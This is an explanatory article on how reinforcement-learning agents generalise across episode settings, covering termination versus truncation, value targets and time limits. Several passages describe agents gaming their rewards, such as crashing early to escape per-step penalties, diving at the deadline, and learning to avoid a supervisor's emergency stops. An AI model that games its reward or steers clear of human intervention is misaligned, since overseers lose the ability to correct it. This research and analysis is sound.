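# How reinforcement-learning agents fail in episode settings they were not trained on, and how to measure it

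## Episodes, episode settings and what it means to generalise

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it reward. The agent practises in episodes, which are runs that begin from some starting position, follow certain rules and end. Agents trained this way have flown drones faster than human champions and achieved superhuman scores in Atari games. But researchers have mostly measured those scores under the conditions the agents practised in, and the scores can collapse after a modest change in conditions.

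For example, Green, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*, trained a simulated racing quadcopter on a single track, Figure8, which it learned to lap in about 2.5 seconds. They then added one gate that its existing route already passed through. The drone cleared the new gate, became unstable and crashed.

The extra gate changed the drone's input even though the best path stayed the same. At every step, the drone's control program receives the position of the next gate relative to the drone, and the position of the following gate relative to the next one. Green and colleagues infer that training on one track had produced something close to a memorised flight. A second check supports this inference. A drone trained on another track, BigS, turned the wrong way at the first gate of a track it had never flown, apparently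 because BigS began with a right-hand turn.

Single-track training gave a success rate of 0.0% across 40 unseen tracks, with 25 runs on each, where success meant completing at least one lap without crashing. A policy trained on many tracks reached 69.8%. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2024) had found the same pattern in *Environment as Policy*, an earlier study from the same laboratory. They trained a separate agent for each of six tracks, and each agent completed its own track in 100% of trials. An agent trained only on a simple oval completed none of the six.

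### Agents, rewards and returns

The standard mathematical model here is the Markov decision process. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), whose definitions much later work uses, defines it with five components: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a distribution of initial states, and a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

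For the racing drone, the state includes its position, orientation and speed. An action sets the total thrust and three rotation rates. The agent earns a positive reward for getting closer to the next gate and for passing through it, and loses 4 points for a crash. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions from what it observes, which may be the full state or only part of it, such as a camera image.

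Training aims at the policy with the highest expected return, the return being the sum of rewards over an episode. In its common discounted form it is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Without a discount the sum could grow for ever in a task that never ends, so researchers either set γ below 1 or fix the number of steps. With γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its face value.

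Much of the field uses Gymnasium for its experiments, an open-source library that gives environments a common programming interface. Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues describe its two central commands in *Gymnasium* (2024). "Reset" starts an episode by putting the environment into an initial state. "Step" carries out one action and returns the new observation, the reward and whether the episode has ended.

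### The parts of an episode setting

An episode setting is everything fixed for an episode apart from the agent. Car Racing, a small driving game that comes with Gymnasium, has all the usual parts of a setting. The middle column below follows the *Car Racing* page from the Farama Foundation, which maintains Gymnasium. The right-hand column gives invented changes, each of which would create a new setting.

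| Part | In Car Racing | A change that makes a new setting |
|---|---|---|
| Start state | The car stands still in the centre of the road | Start it near the verge, already moving |
| Layout | A new random track every episode | Draw only tracks with tight bends |
| Dynamics | A powerful rear-wheel-drive car | Reduce the grip of the tyres |
| Reward | −0.1 per frame, plus 1000/N for each of the N track tiles visited | Drop the charge per frame |
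| Ending rule | By default, a lap counts as complete at 95% of the tiles | Require every tile |
| Boundary | Leaving the playfield costs 100 points and ends the run | Move the edge closer to the road |
| Time limit | A software wrapper stops the run after a set number of steps | Double the number |

A car that visits every tile in 732 frames scores 1000 − 73.2 = 926.8. The same driving would earn a different score under almost any of the changes in the right-hand column, so returns from different settings may not be directly comparable.

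The setting also includes how the environment presents its state to the agent. In Car Racing, the agent sees a 96-by-96-pixel image from above, and an optional variant changes the colours of the track and background at every reset. The variant doesn't change the road or the car's handling, but a recoloured track may still be unfamiliar to a policy that works from pixels.

### Termination and truncation

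Gymnasium distinguishes two kinds of episode ending by their cause. Towers and colleagues define termination as an ending that depends on the state the agent has reached, typically success or failure at the task. In the mathematical model, the agent enters a state that it can never leave and that gives no reward. Truncation is imposed from outside the task, when an episode that could have continued reaches its time limit.

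In a five-lap race, crossing the line for the fifth time terminates the episode, because no further reward can follow. If a step limit stops the car on lap three, the episode is truncated, since the car could still have earned reward on the remaining laps. For a walking robot, the Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* gives falling over as an example of termination, and reaching a time limit or going out of bounds as examples of truncation. The distinction matters because many learning algorithms estimate future reward differently after the two kinds of ending.

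Sometimes the time limit is part of the task itself, as in a contest to drive as far as possible in one minute. Running out of time is then a termination. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* adds that the agent's observation must include the time remaining, or the process is no longer Markov.

Boundaries are even harder to classify. The library's reference page, the Farama Foundation's *Env*, lists an agent "physically going out of bounds" as a possible reason for truncation, treating the edge of a test area as a physical restriction rather than part of the task. But in Car Racing, an agent that leaves the playfield loses 100 points, and the game's page lists this under episode termination. Finishing a lap in Car Racing also counted as truncation until a later version relabelled it. Anyone who counts endings across environments therefore has to check which event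 each label refers to.

### Contexts, and training and test settings

The question of generalisation arises only when there is more than one setting. The contextual Markov decision process represents these settings with a variable c, the context, which picks out one member of a family of decision processes. The environment draws c at the start of an episode and holds it fixed until the end. In Kirk and colleagues' version, the initial states, transitions, rewards and observations may all depend on c, but the set of actions is the same for every c.

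*The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2023) uses the example of a grid of four rooms joined by doorways, with a goal somewhere inside. The context is the agent's starting square, the direction it faces, the goal's location and the doorways' positions. In Procgen, a suite of video games with computer-generated levels, the context is the number the software uses to generate a level. For a self-driving car, it might include the city, the weather and the road surface.

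Context and episode setting are nearly the same thing, but strictly speaking the context does not include a time limit that only truncates episodes, because such a limit is by definition outside the decision process. Two evaluations with identical contexts can therefore give different returns because one lets episodes run longer.

Agents cannot always observe the context. *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes context-aware policies, which take c as an input, from context-oblivious ones, which choose actions from the state alone. A robot trained in simulation usually has no measurement of a real floor's friction, so it has to act without one or estimate the friction from how its feet slip. The rule that c stays fixed during an episode is also a convention, and researchers have begun to relax it. *Dynamic Context Scheduling* (2026) describes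 training with a context that changes during an episode, and reports better generalisation even though the agents did not visit a wider range of states.

To test generalisation, researchers choose one set of contexts for training and another for testing. Procgen's standard protocol is to train on 200 fixed levels for 25 million steps and then test on the full range of levels the software can generate. What a score means depends heavily on how the two sets relate. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) uses separate test sets for interpolation within the range of the training contexts and extrapolation beyond it. By that standard, the 69.8% in the drone study mostly measures interpolation. Of the study's 40 test tracks, 31 came from the same track generator used to train the successful policy, and Green and colleagues say they have not yet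 characterised performance on other families of track.

An evaluation is zero-shot if the agent neither practises nor updates its policy in the test setting. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this restriction to distinguish zero-shot reinforcement learning from transfer learning and meta-learning, which typically allow an agent several episodes to adjust. One of its examples is a heating controller trained to hold a room at 22°C and then tested with a target of 18°C. A zero-shot evaluation scores the controller's first attempts at the new target.

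### The generalisation gap

Write J(π, C) for the average return of policy π over a set of contexts C. The generalisation gap is then

Gap(π) = J(π, training contexts) − J(π, test contexts)

A large positive gap means the agent does much worse in the test settings than in the training settings. This can happen even when both sets come from the same distribution. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that maximising the average return over only a few training contexts typically yields a policy that fits them too closely.

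An agent can lose almost its entire score when the setting changes. Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues (2026), in *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap*, trained an agent to play the bat-and-ball game Breakout in the usual simulator. They then had it play on a separate computer, watching the screen through a camera and sending its moves through an emulated keyboard. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is an average human player, the agent scored 11.6 in the simulator and 0.02 on the separate computer, a gap of about 11.6.

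The formula has known weaknesses as a measure of generalisation. An agent that acts at random will have a gap near zero even though it performs poorly in both settings. The size of the gap also means little if rewards are on different scales in the two sets of contexts. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend looking at test performance first and using the gap as a supplement, mainly to compare algorithms that test about equally well or when a dependable score matters more than a high one. Green and colleagues avoided return because it varies from track to track. They scored each successful run as one divided by its fastest lap time and each failure as zero, then averaged over the tracks.

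A low test score can have several causes. The agent may have learned something that does not carry over. When Zhou and colleagues shifted the cropped camera image by five pixels, which can hardly have made Breakout harder, the score of an agent trained on that camera-and-keyboard system fell from 0.49 to 0.02. Or the agent may never have learned well. The oval-trained drone scored zero on all six tracks, but the results table in Wang and colleagues covers only unseen tracks, so it does not show how well the drone flew the oval. The test may also be harder than the training setting. Breakout through a camera probably is, because an agent trained there from the start, with the same algorithm and the same 10 million steps, reached only 0.49, far below 11.6. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tried to exclude this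 last explanation by changing Atari games in ways meant to make them easier. Human players improved on 13 of the 15 modified games, while the agents' scores dropped severely on most of them. Few studies include such a human comparison. Without one, the usual reference points are the score of random play and the score of an agent trained directly in the test setting.

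## How ending rules shape what the agent learns

The rules for ending training episodes affect the agent's policy, and that effect carries over to any test setting. Ending an episode changes the targets the agent learns from and keeps it from practicing in the states that would have followed.

### The value target

Most reinforcement-learning algorithms keep an estimate of how much discounted reward the agent can still expect from each state. This estimate is the state's value, v(s). After a step from s to a new state s′ with reward r, the algorithm computes a target and moves v(s) a little way towards it:

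target = r, if the step ends in a termination

target = r + γv(s′), otherwise

The term γv(s′) is the agent's estimate of future reward, and using one estimate to improve another is called bootstrapping. The update includes this term when an episode is truncated but not when it terminates, since no reward can follow a termination. Q-learning, which keeps a value for each action in each state, follows the same rule and uses the value of the best action in s′ as v(s′).

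For years much published code ignored the difference between termination and truncation. Gym, the library that Gymnasium replaced, reported every ending through a single signal called "done", and the Farama Foundation found that many implementations dropped the bootstrap term whenever that signal appeared. In July 2022 it checked the top four Google results for "DQN tutorial" (DQN, or deep Q-network, is a widely taught form of Q-learning), and only one handled truncation correctly. An agent trained with the faulty code learned from targets computed as if no reward could follow once time ran out.

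### A penalty or an escape

Suppose an agent earns 1 point at every step and the discount factor γ is 0.9. If the episode never ends, each state is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. An ordinary step has a target of 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, while a step that terminates the episode has a target of 1. Termination therefore lowers the target by 9, even though the reward function contains no penalty for it.

If the agent instead loses 1 point at every step, perhaps because the designer wants it to hurry, each state is worth −10. An ordinary step has a target of −10 and a terminating step has a target of −1, so the agent gains 9 points by crashing as soon as it can. A crash penalty of 5 won't prevent this, since −6 is still better than −10. The penalty has to exceed 9, or 99 if γ is 0.99.

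When an episode terminates instead of continuing, the agent loses γv(s′), the discounted value of the next state. If v(s′) is negative, the agent gains by terminating, so a designer can't freely shift all the rewards up or down. In fixed-length episodes, subtracting 2 from every reward lowers every policy's return by the same amount and doesn't change their ranking. But if the agent can end the episode, the same subtraction may teach it to end episodes it would otherwise have learned to prolong.

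The sign of v(s′) also depends on how good the agent currently is. In a maze that subtracts 1 point per step and gives 50 at the exit, a skilled agent has a positive value almost everywhere, while a beginner that has never found the exit expects only to lose points. If the maze also has a pit that ends the episode, the beginner may learn to jump into it and never discover the 50 points.

Some agents choose when to stop. *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an image model that inspects its own picture and then either edits it or declares it DONE. The main version of the training gave a penalty of 0.5 for declaring DONE on a wrong picture and no bonus for declaring it on a correct one, so stopping broke even only when the model was certain. A second version added a bonus for stopping on a correct picture and a penalty of 0.5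 for editing one that was already correct, which lowered the break-even point to 50% confidence. The model began to give up on pictures it could still have repaired, and final accuracy fell from 82 to 79. Of its 116 final failures, 112 were wrong pictures on which it had declared DONE. Both versions used the same starting model, prompt stream and random seed, which makes the comparison clean, but a 3-point difference on one seed could partly be luck. The make-up of the failures is better evidence that lowering the break-even point changed the model's behaviour.

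An agent can also escape penalties in a subtler way when an ending is only a probability. *CaT* (2024), short for "Constraints as Terminations", trains legged robots using limits, for example on joint torque, in place of some penalties. Breaking a limit raises a termination probability δ, and the algorithm multiplies the step's reward by 1 − δ. If all rewards are positive, breaking a limit always lowers the reward. But robot designers usually add penalties for wasted power or jerky movement, and the factor shrinks those too, so with δ at 0.75, a penalty of 4 becomes a penalty of 1.

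*Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026), on a robot designed to walk and handle objects on the Moon, points out that a policy that breaks the limit is "rewarded twice over", because it keeps any advantage it gained by doing so and also receives a smaller penalty for jerky movement. As the termination probability δ approaches 1, the penalty disappears, and the agent has no reason to prefer a small jerk to a large one. The paper's remedy is to make every reward term non-negative, so that smooth movement earns a bounded bonus and jerky movement earns less of it. The termination probability can then only reduce the return.

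### Leaving the permitted region

The label on a boundary affects training because the value target depends on it. The Farama Foundation's guide treats going out of bounds as truncation, but the foundation's *Cart Pole*, like Car Racing, departs from the guide. In this standard beginner's task, a cart slides left and right to keep a pole upright. The episode terminates if the cart leaves the range from −2.4 to 2.4, just as it does if the pole tilts by more than 12 degrees. The documentation explains the position limit as the point where the centre of the cart reaches the edge of the display. By the guide's reasoning, that sounds more like a physical restriction than a failure at balancing.

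Other environments also treat leaving the allowed area as a failure, as CartPole does. In the Farama Foundation's *Lunar Lander*, a spacecraft that drifts out of the side of the view gets −100 on its final step, the same as for a crash. OmniDrones, a simulator for training drones, classes both flying too far away and hitting the ground as misbehaviour that ends the episode. *Terminations*, part of the documentation for the robot-training library mjlab, explains that a designer writes a function to detect the condition and can change the ending from a failure to a truncation by adding one setting, "time_out=True".

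CartPole can illustrate the label's effect near the edge. The agent earns 1 point per step. With γ at 0.99, a state in which it can balance the pole indefinitely is worth 100. Suppose the cart is about to cross the line at 2.4 with the pole well balanced. The agent can let the cart cross, or it can reverse sharply. Reversing keeps the cart inside the line but, in this invented example, has a 20% chance of dropping the pole at once.

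| Choice near the edge | Target if crossing is a termination | Target if crossing is a truncation |
|---|---|---|
| Let the cart cross | 1 | 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100 |
| Reverse sharply | 1 + 0.99 × 0.8 × 100 = 80.2 | 80.2 |

When crossing the edge is labeled a termination, the agent learns to reverse and eventually to stay away from the edge. It learns to roll across if the crossing is labeled a truncation, because the learning target then includes all the reward it would have earned by balancing on the other side.

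The value of 100 beyond the line is a guess that training never corrects, because the episode stops there and no step in the agent's data starts from that side. A neural network will probably extend the high values it has learned just inside the line to the far side. A table of values that starts at zero would leave the far side at zero, so the target for crossing would be 1, the same as for a termination. The effect of the label therefore depends partly on how the agent stores its estimates.

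The environment counts the score the same way whether the ending is labelled termination or truncation. A cart that crosses the line at step 120 has a return of 120 out of a possible 500. An agent trained with truncation can therefore look incompetent when it is doing what its training targets favoured. If the test track is longer, the agent trained with termination is at a disadvantage, because it still risks dropping the pole to avoid a line that no longer matters.

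An explicit penalty for ending the episode removes most of this ambiguity. CartPole has an optional reward scheme that gives a reward of 0 on ordinary steps and −1 on the last one. Balancing forever then has a return of 0. Crossing the line has a target of about −1 whether the ending is labelled a termination or a truncation, provided the penalty still applies to truncations. Reversing has a target of −0.2, so the agent turns back in either case.

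### When the stop itself changes behaviour

Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, tested the two labels on endings imposed by a supervisor, a person who watches a robot and presses an emergency stop when it does something unacceptable. The experiments simulated this person with an expert policy. By default, the expert stopped the agent whenever the agent's action was worse than its own by more than a set margin. The agent started with a policy copied from demonstrations. Training then penalized it 1 point for each stop, while another term in the objective kept it close to the original policy.

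In one check on Lunar Lander, Pronovost and colleagues set the penalty for a stop to zero. The agent then had nothing to learn and should have settled on the policy it started with. But when they marked the stops as terminations, the agent still learned to avoid them, and its success rate collapsed. Their method therefore treats stops as truncations, which changes the target for a stopped step from −e to −e + γv(s′), where e is 1 if a stop occurred and 0 otherwise.

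The result is consistent with the arithmetic above, in which ending the episode loses the agent nothing if all future reward is zero. The penalty was zero, but the objective still rewarded actions that the original policy favoured. The underlying algorithm also gives the agent a bonus for varying its actions, known as entropy regularisation. The agent can't earn either reward after the episode ends.

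*Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about entropy in its analysis of safe control. Ending the episode at a failure adds to the penalty for failing, because the agent can't collect any more of the entropy bonus. An ending with no explicit penalty may therefore still carry a large one. For example, an agent that picks evenly among four actions has an entropy of ln 4, or about 1.39, at each step. If the algorithm weights entropy by 0.1 and γ is 0.99, ending the episode loses the agent about 13.9 points of discounted future bonuses, even in a task with no reward.

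Even with correct labels, an agent can avoid an ending without doing the task. Pronovost and colleagues also tried a supervisor that stopped the lander only when it descended too fast near the ground. An agent trained solely to avoid stops learned to stay away from the ground, while their own method, which also draws on the original policy, learned to land. They then tested both without the supervisor, and so without the ending rule used in training. The agent that had learned to stay away from the ground still did so.

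With their method, some landers crashed into the ground when the supervisor reacted only to horizontal movement, because that supervisor had never penalised crashing.

### States that drop out of training

Ending an episode early also limits what the agent observes. *ReBound* (2026), on training fast-driving vehicles, gives the value target for an episode that terminates at a collision and notes that the agent then estimates its return only up to the first collision. Such an agent cannot distinguish a wreck from a scrape it could drive away from, because both have the target r and the agent gets no data after either.

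Ending training episodes at the first collision does no harm as long as the test setting also stops there. But a real robot's policy still has to send commands to the motors after the robot falls over. If every training episode ended with the fall, the policy was never trained to choose those commands.

Researchers who want humanoid robots to get up again have therefore changed the ending rules:

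- *Robust and Generalized Humanoid Motion Tracking* (2026) keeps the usual rule, which ends an episode when the robot becomes unstable, for most of its simulated robots. Each has a 15% chance of assignment to a recovery group, which starts in random poses and gets 3 seconds to stand up before the rule applies.
- *Stubborn* (2026) makes the ending random. Once the robot strays too far from the movement it should copy, the episode ends at each step with a small probability, chosen so that the robot has 200 more steps on average. That works out at 0.5% per step, and gives a robot that stays in trouble a 61% chance of at least 100 further steps of practice.
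- *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) does not end episodes on collision at all, except when the robot exceeds its speed limits, and discourages damaging falls through the reward.
- *ROOF* (2026), which trains robots to stand up under low obstacles, switches off some early endings in the later stages of training, so that practice continues after a failed attempt.

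The robots' recovery skills depend on more than the ending rule. *Robust and Generalized Humanoid Motion Tracking*, for instance, also pulls the fallen robot upwards at first and gradually withdraws the help. But longer episodes are necessary, because a robot can't learn to stand up from states in which its training episodes always end.

Pronovost and colleagues measured the effect of missing states more directly in the intervention study, by making their simulated supervisor unreliable in two ways. When it overlooked 99% of the steps on which it should have intervened, their method's success rate fell only from 0.99 to 0.95. False alarms reduced the success rate more, to 0.91 when a faultless episode of typical length had a 90% chance of a false stop, and to 0.61 when that chance was 99%.

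They attribute this to missing data, since the agent never sees what would have come after a false stop. The two percentages are on different scales, one per step and the other per episode. A false stop also penalizes the agent one point for a harmless action, so the missing data may not explain the whole loss.

Ending episodes on collision can fail even at its intended purpose. Leite, Conceição and Grilo (2026), in *IMAGINE*, trained teams of simulated drones to explore unfamiliar indoor floor plans. The team earned reward for each newly discovered piece of floor, and the standard episode lasted 1,000 steps. A variant called "Kill on Collision" ended the episode as soon as a drone hit something. The researchers expected this to teach the drones to avoid collisions and so navigate better, but the standard fixed-length episodes did better by a factor of 5.

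Their expectation was reasonable given how the value target is calculated. All the rewards were positive or zero, so a termination should have acted as a penalty. Missing data is one plausible explanation for the failure. Drones collide often early in training, and a team that stops at its first collision will rarely reach the far rooms, let alone learn how to explore them. Shorter episodes could also explain part of the gap directly, because they leave less time to discover anything, whatever the drones have learned. The comparison gives a single overall factor and doesn't separate these effects.

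Leite and colleagues then tried an explicit penalty of 3 points per collision, and the drones learned to stay still. The penalty caused this, not the ending rule. One point corresponds to the largest area a drone could uncover in one step, so a collision cancelled the reward from three perfect steps. A drone that uncovers a fifth of that maximum per step scores higher by staying still once its chance of a collision exceeds about 7% per step. Early in training, a drone in a cluttered room could easily collide more often than that. The drones started moving again when they were rewarded only for new area, with no collision penalty.

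### The case for ending early

Still, most designers have a good reason to cut episodes short. A robot that has fallen and can't get up will produce thousands of nearly identical steps in which no action makes a difference. *MIMIC-MJX* (2025), which trains simulated animal bodies to imitate recorded movements, ends an episode when the body strays too far from the recording in position, orientation or joint angles. The stated purpose is to keep unrecoverable states out of the training data, so the agent learns more from the same number of steps.

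However, whether a state is unrecoverable depends on the agent and the task. Lying on the floor is wasted time for an agent that only has to copy a walk, but it is the starting position for the humanoids described above.

Estermann, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2024), in *PUZZLES*, measured the benefit in a setting where wasted time is easy to recognise. Their benchmark has 40 logic puzzles, most with no limit on the number of moves, so a poor agent can revisit the same states indefinitely. They trained DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment, on a selection of the puzzles at a difficulty meant for people, with a reward only at the end. For some agents, an extra rule ended the episode once the same state had come up more than 10 times. The table gives the share of puzzles solved.

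| Longest episode allowed | Without the repetition rule | With the repetition rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 steps | 26.8% | 26.1% |
| 100,000 steps | 25.2% | 31.5% |

The rule helped only when episodes could otherwise become very long. Estermann and colleagues suggest that it offers a better compromise because it allows long solutions while cutting hopeless attempts short. The lower cap already cut off most of the wasted steps, which would explain why the rule added nothing there. The experiment covers one algorithm and a subset of the puzzles, so the gain of 6.3 percentage points may not carry over to other tasks. Repeating a state is also an unusually safe reason to end an episode. In a puzzle with no hidden information, an agent that returns to an earlier position has made no progress, and it could reach anything that follows by a shorter route.

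### What an ending gives away

A well-chosen ending speeds up learning because its designer has built in knowledge about the task, such as that a tilted pole means failure or that a car on the hilltop means success. This is a problem in research on reward learning and imitation learning, where the agent is supposed to work out the goal from human feedback or demonstrations without seeing the true reward.

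The maintainers of imitation, a software library for imitation and reward learning, point out under the heading "Variable Horizon Environments Considered Harmful" that a learner can solve CartPole or MountainCar knowing only the sign of the reward. In CartPole, a learner that believes every step is worth +1 will try to make the episode last, and the only way to do that is to balance the pole within the permitted range. In MountainCar, a weak car has to reach the top of a hill, and the episode ends when it gets there. A learner that believes every step is worth −1 will try to end the episode quickly, which means reaching the top.

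Some algorithms have a built-in bias towards rewards of one sign, which may happen to suit the task. The maintainers cite a 2021 result by Kostrikov and colleagues on GAIL, a method that trains an agent to behave so that a classifier can't distinguish it from an expert. GAIL reached a third of the expert's performance without seeing any demonstrations. A method biased towards positive rewards will score well on tasks that favour long episodes and poorly on tasks the agent should finish quickly. Researchers may then mistake the bias for a difference in quality between algorithms. Kostrikov and colleagues proposed a correction, but the maintainers object that it only lets all algorithms exploit the leaked information equally well.

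Fixed-length episodes show whether the learned reward itself is useful. If CartPole always ran for 500 steps, even after the pole fell, a learned reward of +1 per step would give every policy the same return of 500 and teach the agent nothing. By default, the library therefore blocks training with GAIL and two related methods in environments where episode length varies. The check doesn't apply to methods that learn from individual steps, since these can't exploit the ending.

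The maintainers do allow exceptions, such as when a robot has to solve a Rubik's cube and the episode ends if it falls over. The ending rule still gives the robot some information about how to do the task, but the objection is weaker here because staying upright is a very small part of solving the cube. In that case, the maintainers ask researchers to disclose the ending rule prominently.

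## Running longer or shorter than in training

The time limit on training episodes determines which states an agent practises in and how much future reward its actions appear to bring, even though it changes neither the layout nor the physics. A policy can therefore come to depend on that limit and fail when a test episode runs longer or stops sooner.

In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018) studied time limits that are part of the task and time limits that researchers add only to give the agent more varied practice. They showed how learning goes wrong when an agent can't see a limit that is part of the task, or treats an added limit as the end of all reward.

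### Agents that cannot see the clock

Many agents receive no information about time. If they face a real deadline, a moment with 300 steps left can look identical to one with a single step left, a problem Pardo and colleagues call state-aliasing. In a task that gives 1 point per step, with γ at 0.99, the same state is worth about 95 points with 300 steps left, 39 with 50 left and 1 on the final step. An agent without a clock must assign all three cases the same value. When Pardo and colleagues tested this on InvertedPendulum, a pole-balancing task, the ordinary agent learned a constant value, while an agent that received the remaining time as an extra input learned that the value falls as the deadline approaches.

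An agent that cannot observe the time experiences the deadline as a random chance that the episode will end, and this chance depends on the agent's behaviour. For example, if the agent stays in its starting state for all T steps, one in T of its steps there ends the episode, but if it always leaves at once, the episode never ends from that state. Its value estimates can therefore shift as its policy changes, even though the environment stays the same.

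The smallest example in the paper is the "last moment" problem. The agent starts in state A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to state B for 1 point. State B has no exit, and the agent loses 1 point for each step it spends there. With a limit of five steps, jumping on the last step earns 1 point, jumping on the fourth earns 0, and jumping on the first earns 1 − 4 = −3. The best plan is to wait four steps and then jump.

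An agent that can see the remaining time can learn this plan. An agent that can't see it has to apply the same rule at every step, because state A always looks the same. If the rule is to jump, the agent jumps immediately and scores −3. Choosing randomly doesn't solve the problem, since jumping with a probability of one half at each step scores about −2.1 on average. The agent does best by never jumping, which scores 0.

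It also matters whether the agent sees the time elapsed or the time remaining. Pardo and colleagues note that the time elapsed is enough if the limit never changes. But if an agent that sees only the time elapsed has learned to jump on step 5 and the test lasts 10 steps, it spends five steps in the trap and scores −4. An agent that sees the time remaining could still wait until the last step to jump.

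Their second example shows how the confusion spreads through the value estimates. In a small grid, one corner holds a goal worth 50 points and the opposite corner holds a goal worth 20. The agent loses 1 point for each move and none for staying still. The episode ends when the agent reaches a goal or after three steps. The agents use Q-learning with γ = 0.99.

For the agent without a clock, a cell next to the 50-point goal is worth 49. From a cell further out, the episode carries on after the agent's next move in about two cases out of three, and otherwise time runs out. The value of such a cell is therefore

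v = −1 + ⅔ × 0.99 × (value of the best neighbouring cell)

This gives about 31 points two moves from the goal, 20 points three moves away and 12 points four moves away. No agent can make four moves in a three-step episode, so the last figure should be 0, the score for staying still. Bootstrapping has passed value from cells where the goal is within reach to cells where it isn't. Methods that learn only from complete returns avoid this error, but they still can't solve the last-moment problem without a clock.

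Pardo and colleagues compared three versions of the agent on this grid:

| Agent | Sees time left? | Bootstraps at the time limit? | Learned behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | No | Heads for the nearest goal, even if there is too little time |
| Time-aware | Yes | No | Heads for the nearest goal if there is time, otherwise stays still |
| Built for unlimited time | No | Yes | Heads for the 50-point goal |

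The time-aware agent is optimal for three-step episodes and the agent in the last row is optimal without a time limit, but each would do badly in the other's setting. Suppose a test stops after three steps, and the agent built for unlimited time starts next to the 20-point goal but more than three moves from the 50-point goal. It heads for the 50 points and scores −3, when a single move would have earned 19. The time-aware agent would often settle for 20 points, or none, in a test long enough for it to collect 50.

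An agent that can observe the time left can also adjust how much risk it takes. In another of their tasks, a car sits in a slow queue nine places from an exit worth 1 point. Staying in the queue moves the car forward with a probability of 50% per step. Overtaking raises this to 80% but adds a 10% chance of a crash that ends the episode. An agent that always overtakes reaches the exit only about 35% of the time, even with no deadline, so overtaking makes sense only when time is short. The time-aware agent learned to choose based on the time left and the distance to the exit. The standard agent learned a fixed mixture of the two actions, and this mixture differed between random seeds.

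Pardo and colleagues then added the remaining time to the input of PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, and performance improved on many of the simulated control tasks they tested. On several, the standard version did as well at first but then levelled off. A walking robot that falls early rarely reaches the time limit, so the inconsistency matters only once the robot can walk. The extra input is still not routine. Seven years later, Jia and Chen (2025) wrote in *Time-Aware Policy Learning for Adaptive and Punctual Robot Control* that most robot-learning algorithms take no account of time, and proposed a framework that makes time an explicit input.

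### A dive at the deadline

An agent that knows when its episode will end can learn a policy that works only until then. Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward and for each step it stays up. Pardo and colleagues trained it with a 300-step limit. The time-aware agent learned to throw itself forward just before the end to gain a little extra distance, a move they call a "photo finish". If the simulation had continued, the robot would have fallen, ending the episode.

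The dive is a good choice under a 300-step limit. By falling, the robot loses only the reward it could have earned afterwards, and at step 299 almost none is left. So this policy would get an excellent score on a 300-step test.

If the clock in a longer test counts down from 300 as in training, the robot dives and falls. If it counts down from 1,000, the policy receives values it never received in training. A designer could instead rescale the clock to always cover the same range, but it would then advance at a different speed than in training.

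In *TAPE*, Pan (2026) trained agents on episodes of at most 32 steps and tested them on episodes of at most 64. The agents try to set all 32 cells of a binary tape to zero by flipping one cell per step, while a hidden rule updates the whole tape after each flip. Their input includes the fraction of the episode that has passed, which was rescaled for the longer test episodes. With the longer limit, a DQN agent's success rate fell from 7.3% to 7.0% under rules from the training set and from 4.8% to 4.1% under new ones.

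Extra time should not lower the success rate, because an episode ends as soon as the agent succeeds. An agent that behaved as before for the first 32 steps would succeed at least as often. The clock is a likely cause of the drops, since it runs at half speed in a 64-step episode, which changes the agent's input from the second step onwards. However, the drops are all smaller than one percentage point, and the success rates were already very low.

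Hopper can also learn to dive when there is no deadline. In *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic*, Farrahi and Mahmood (2025) used soft actor-critic (SAC), another common algorithm, and turned the task into one endless run in which a fallen robot reappears upright and continues earning reward. Diving is faster than hopping, so in most runs the agent earned more reward per step than an agent trained on ordinary episodes. But its return between falls stayed below 1,000, roughly the score for standing still. The agent learned to hop properly once they removed the constant reward for each step and subtracted 500 points for each fall.

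Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, found a similar trade-off with a simulated humanoid. They trained one SAC policy with an objective that included reward earned after a fall and another with an objective that included only reward earned before it, then ran both for 10,000 steps. The first earned 8.01 points per step and fell about 164 times. The second earned 6.16 points per step and fell 1.4 times on average. Which policy did better in the long run depends on whether falls matter to the robot's user.

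### Learning to carry on past the limit

For tasks with no natural end, Pardo and colleagues proposed partial-episode bootstrapping. When the time limit cuts an episode short, the algorithm adds its estimate of what the last state is worth, as the value-target rule requires for any truncation. The value of a state at step t is then

v(s) = expected value of [discounted reward up to step T + γᵀ⁻ᵗ × v(s_T)]

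where T is the time limit and s_T is the state the agent has reached by then. If the estimate of v(s_T) is accurate, it no longer matters where the cut falls.

PPO with partial-episode bootstrapping significantly outperformed standard PPO on Hopper and on Walker2d, a two-legged robot. Training episodes lasted at most 300 steps, and test episodes could last up to a million. The advantage held even when standard PPO trained with the default limit of 1,000 steps. Training episodes of 200 steps were enough for Hopper to learn to hop for at least a million steps, about two hours of simulated time.

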